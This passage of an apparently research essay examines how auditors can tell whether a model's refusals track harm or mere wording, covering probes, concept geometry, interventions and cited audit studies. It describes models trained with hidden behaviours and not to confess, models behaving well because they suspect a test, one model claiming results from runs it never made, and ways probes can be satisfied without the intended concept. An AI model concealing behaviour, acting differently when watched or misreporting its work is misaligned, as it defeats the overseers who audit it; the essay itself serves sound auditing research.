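The ratio is 1.5 in the first case and 9 in the second. The starting odds matter as well. If only one model in ten learns the intended concept, a ratio of 9 raises the probability that this model learned it to 50%.

When most models show a pattern, its absence is more informative than its presence. In the first case, 10 of the models that learned harm and 40 of those that learned wording lack the pattern. Its absence therefore lowers confidence that a model learned harm from 50% to 20%, while its presence raises that confidence only to 60%.

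Weak results can add up to strong evidence, but only slowly. Starting from even odds, an auditor needs six independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, to get past 90% probability. Decoding accuracy, CCGP and PS are not independent when computed from the same activations, so an auditor can't count them as three results.

These percentages are illustrative. Auditors could measure the actual rates for PS and CCGP by training many models with and without a planted shortcut, but they would need fairly large samples. If two of 20 shortcut models showed the pattern, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 32%, and at that rate the auditor's 90% confidence would fall to 74%.

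Rates from models with planted behaviours might not apply to other models either. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent tried to identify each behaviour. In models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model put its planted bias into words and how well an auditing agent could identify that bias without access to the model's internals. A planted shortcut that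 the model readily mentions is probably a poor substitute for an unintended one.

### An ordered set of tests

The order of the tests matters because some results are ambiguous until others are known. The auditor should also choose the layer, the token and the score before looking at results. With 40 layers and ten pairs of prompts, there are 400 possible directions, and the best of the 400 will score well even if none tracks harm.

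| Test | What the auditor does | What would count against the intended concept |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Writes requests that separate harm from each suspected shortcut and records which ones the model refuses | Refusals follow the wording when wording and harm disagree |
| Controls | Repeats the measurement with shuffled labels, with an untrained copy of the model, and with a classifier that sees only the words | Harm is no easier to read in any layer than in the controls |
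| Held-out conditions | Finds the harm direction on some topics, prompts and formats, tests it on others, and scores each one separately | The harm direction fails or reverses, while the wording direction carries over |
| Intervention | Changes only the harm component, only the wording component, or a random component of the same size | Changing the wording component flips refusals, while changing the harm component does no more than the random change |

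Crossing harm with wording comes first because otherwise the auditor can't tell which of the two a later result reflects. The crossed requests also provide behavioural evidence before anyone examines the model's internals. If the model complies with calmly worded harmful requests and refuses to help with frozen programs, its refusals follow the wording, regardless of its geometry.

The other failures are harder to interpret. If a harm direction does no better than the controls, the claim is unsupported, but the model might still represent harm in a form that a flat boundary can't detect. If a direction reverses on new topics, the cause may be the examples the auditor used to find it. The auditor should vary those examples and repeat the test before counting the result against the model.

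An intervention that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the edit may have been badly made or later layers may have undone it. An auditor can check by replacing the whole activation with one from a request that the model treats differently. If that changes the answer but changing only the harm component does not, the result is evidence that the harm component at that layer does not control the answer.

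A model that passes every test may still rely on a shortcut that the auditor didn't think of. For example, it might refuse requests because they resemble a certain style of exam question, which the auditor happened to use for all the harmful requests. Each additional yes-or-no property that the auditor tests doubles the number of combinations. Harm plus five other properties makes 64, and someone has to write and label requests for each. The labels may also be unreliable, because people disagree about whether some requests are harmful.

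### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason if the method for choosing what to change is too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. For refusals, the algorithm might be to decide whether a request is harmful and refuse if it is. Researchers train a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. To test the map, they replace one variable with its value from another input, translate the result back into an activation, and let the network continue. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of outputs that match the algorithm's.

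Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible map is allowed, a perfect one exists between any algorithm and any network under fairly mild conditions. Each layer's activation must identify the input exactly, and for every possible output, each layer must have an activation that produces it. The algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the layers, and the network must already solve the task. The map itself can then identify both inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and return an activation that makes the network give that answer.

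They also trained such maps. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model has to name Juana. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even on untrained, randomly initialized Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model had finished training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even they may partly learn the task themselves.

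The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it will work on inputs outside its training data. Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, and its accuracy was low. An auditor who used an untrained model as a control and held out some conditions would probably have caught both problems.

Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear functions if there is reason to think the model encodes the feature linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex the map may be. Concept geometry has an advantage here because PS compares differences between averages and leaves almost nothing to fit, so it can't succeed through fitting alone, as a flexible map can. But it will miss a concept that the model encodes in a curved or rotated form.

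Even if an auditor uses only linear maps, the test prompts still need to vary harm and wording independently. When the only prompts are a request about a bomb and a request about bread, a model that refuses alarming wording gives the same answers as an algorithm that detects harm. A linear map could then appear to swap the "harm" variable perfectly when it is actually changing the component that represents wording.

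### Trained geometry and suspected tests

A pattern loses much of its value as evidence once developers train for it. Suppose that 90% of concept models and 10% of shortcut models have a highly parallel harm direction, and developers then add a loss that rewards such a direction. If 85% of shortcut models then have one too, and the share of concept models stays at 90%, finding one raises an auditor's probability that a model is a concept model from 50% to only 51%. Training could satisfy the loss by giving a shortcut model a parallel direction that its refusals don't use. If the loss relied on labels from data where harm and wording nearly always coincide, training might also just make the wording direction more parallel.

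Training on geometry improved inference when Zeng and Wang tried it, so it may be worth doing. But an auditor of such a model would have to rely on measurements the developers kept out of training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes a partial separation of this kind. During most of post-training, the company ran probes for dishonesty, reward hacking and other concerns on every transcript. It never trained directly on the probe scores, but it did sometimes fix training problems that the probes revealed. Repeating such fixes until the probes stop flagging problems would select for low probe scores, though much more weakly than training on the scores would.

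An auditor would also need to vary whether the model suspects a test separately from whether the request is harmful. Anthropic had another model rate how suspicious its audit scenarios were, and all its measures of evaluation awareness were higher for the more suspicious ones. In one scenario, someone asks an assistant to buy nuclear material. A harmful request in alarming words may therefore also look more like a test. A direction that seems to track harm could partly track suspicion of a test, and that suspicion could be why a model refuses.

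Crossing harm, wording and realism would give eight kinds of request, but it is hard to know which ones seem real to the model. Anthropic compared three measures of this. The first used probes built from contrasting prompts, and the second used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short descriptions. For the third, Anthropic asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. The measures agreed only weakly. For audits based on real coding sessions, the probes gave scores similar to those from actual use, while the other two gave markedly higher scores.

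An auditor can learn that a model suspects a test without learning why it behaves well. In one case, someone wrote the start of a harmful answer for Mythos 5, and the model continued it briefly, then stopped and declined. The descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned a test, but Anthropic could not determine whether the suspicion contributed to the refusal.

The company also tried suppressing the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, and reports that behaviour generally changed little. An auditor could do the same and then recompute PS for harm. A large drop would suggest that the direction had depended on the model's suspicion that it was being tested. If the score stayed about the same, that would be weaker evidence that the direction did not depend on suspicion, because the suppression may have missed part of the model's representation of being evaluated.

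### What audits measure now

*AuditBench* compares 13 sets of tools, none of which measures PS or CCGP. The tools that work on activations include sparse autoencoders, steering, activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations) and the logit lens, which reads a prediction of the next token from a middle layer. One steering tool used an honesty direction, the difference between activations on honest and dishonest responses. This tool comes closest to using a concept direction as defined here, but Sheshadri and colleagues used it to change the models' answers and did not test whether the direction stayed the same across conditions.

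| What the auditing agent could use | Hidden behaviours identified |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and many prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many text completions | 58.0% |

The three best tools needed no access to activations. Each used a second model to write varied prompts for the model under audit. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent. The agent might use the tool too little, fail to separate signal from noise, or not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A high PS would be hard to use for the same reasons, since it is a score for a concept the agent must already have thought of.

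Anthropic's June system card comes closer to the ordered tests in its study of whether the model was aware of being graded during training. The researchers compared the activation at the end of a short sentence about writing code with the activations for versions that mentioned a training episode or a grader. They then calculated the cosine between the resulting directions and the activations from coding tasks. The cosines were higher in tasks that gave the model more opportunity to exploit its grader and, within those tasks, higher still in transcripts where the natural language autoencoder had found signs of grader awareness.

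When the researchers steered the model away from grader awareness, it became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or announce that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell. As a control, they used a direction from two sentences about a train, one arriving and one leaving. They also found little grader awareness in transcripts from real use inside the company.

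This study has a control, a comparison between settings and an intervention, but the tasks that were easier to exploit also had different prompts and objectives, so the cosines might partly reflect those differences. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common, but the measured awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the prompts also affected the habits. Each steering direction came from a single pair of prompts, which is risky given how much Noël's directions changed with wording. The study also used a somewhat different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

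The white-box part of this card reports cosines with concept directions, but not PS or CCGP. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has even less concept geometry, because its white-box analysis uses only the natural language autoencoder. In one example, the model claimed that one version of a game strategy had won decisively "in my runs", but the descriptions of its activations indicated that it had never run anything. This evidence is more direct than a parallelism score, but the earlier card warns that these descriptions can be hallucinated and do not establish that the model is acting on the ideas they mention.

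### When geometry would be worth measuring

One objection to measuring geometry at all is that an auditor who has crossed requests can just give them to the model. In the example, the two models' refusals on the email and the frozen program distinguish them, while their geometry at that layer is identical. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, supports this objection. It compares each method with an auditor who has the same budget of questions but no access to internals. When models explained their decisions faithfully, questioning them worked at least as well as every method that used internals.

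The benchmark treats models that give no explanation, or a misleading one, as separate cases. For these, it highlights gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input or network contributes to an output. This supports looking inside models whose explanations are missing or misleading, but it isn't evidence for PS or CCGP in particular.

Geometry is most useful when a model behaves well throughout the audit for reasons the auditor can't observe. If the model refuses every harmful request because it detects signs of a test, its answers won't show what it would do in ordinary use, and its explanations of them may be unreliable. Its activations may still show whether it represents harm separately from alarming wording and from the signs of a test. If it does, the auditor still has to establish which of the three its refusals depend on. If harm can't be read from any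 layer, even with nonlinear probes and many kinds of request, the model is unlikely to be using it. That result would be more useful than a high PS, because a model can't act on a property that its activations don't encode in some form.

Geometry could also help the auditor find requests worth reading. With one direction for harm and another for wording, the auditor could search millions of real conversations for requests that score high on one and low on the other. The directions would not need to be perfect, because people would read the results. In the example, the wording component is more than three times as long as the harm component, so the auditor would have good reason to start with calmly worded harmful requests.

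Applying a concept direction takes little compute once it has been found, so Anthropic could run probes on every transcript during most of the training after pretraining. Behavioural tests cover only the situations that auditors stage, whereas a probe can run on every conversation. But if the probe's training examples never separated harm from alarming wording, it will flag harmless questions about killing a frozen program and miss calmly worded requests for access to a neighbour's email, and it will repeat these errors across a very large number of conversations.

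Researchers could measure how much concept geometry adds to an audit by training pairs of models that give the same answers to every familiar request and in every setting that looks like a test, but follow different rules in ordinary use. Auditors who did not know which model was which would then try to tell them apart. All of them could ask the same number of questions, but only some would use concept geometry, and the rest would have no access to activations. The results would also provide the percentages missing from the odds calculation, at least for shortcuts planted this way.
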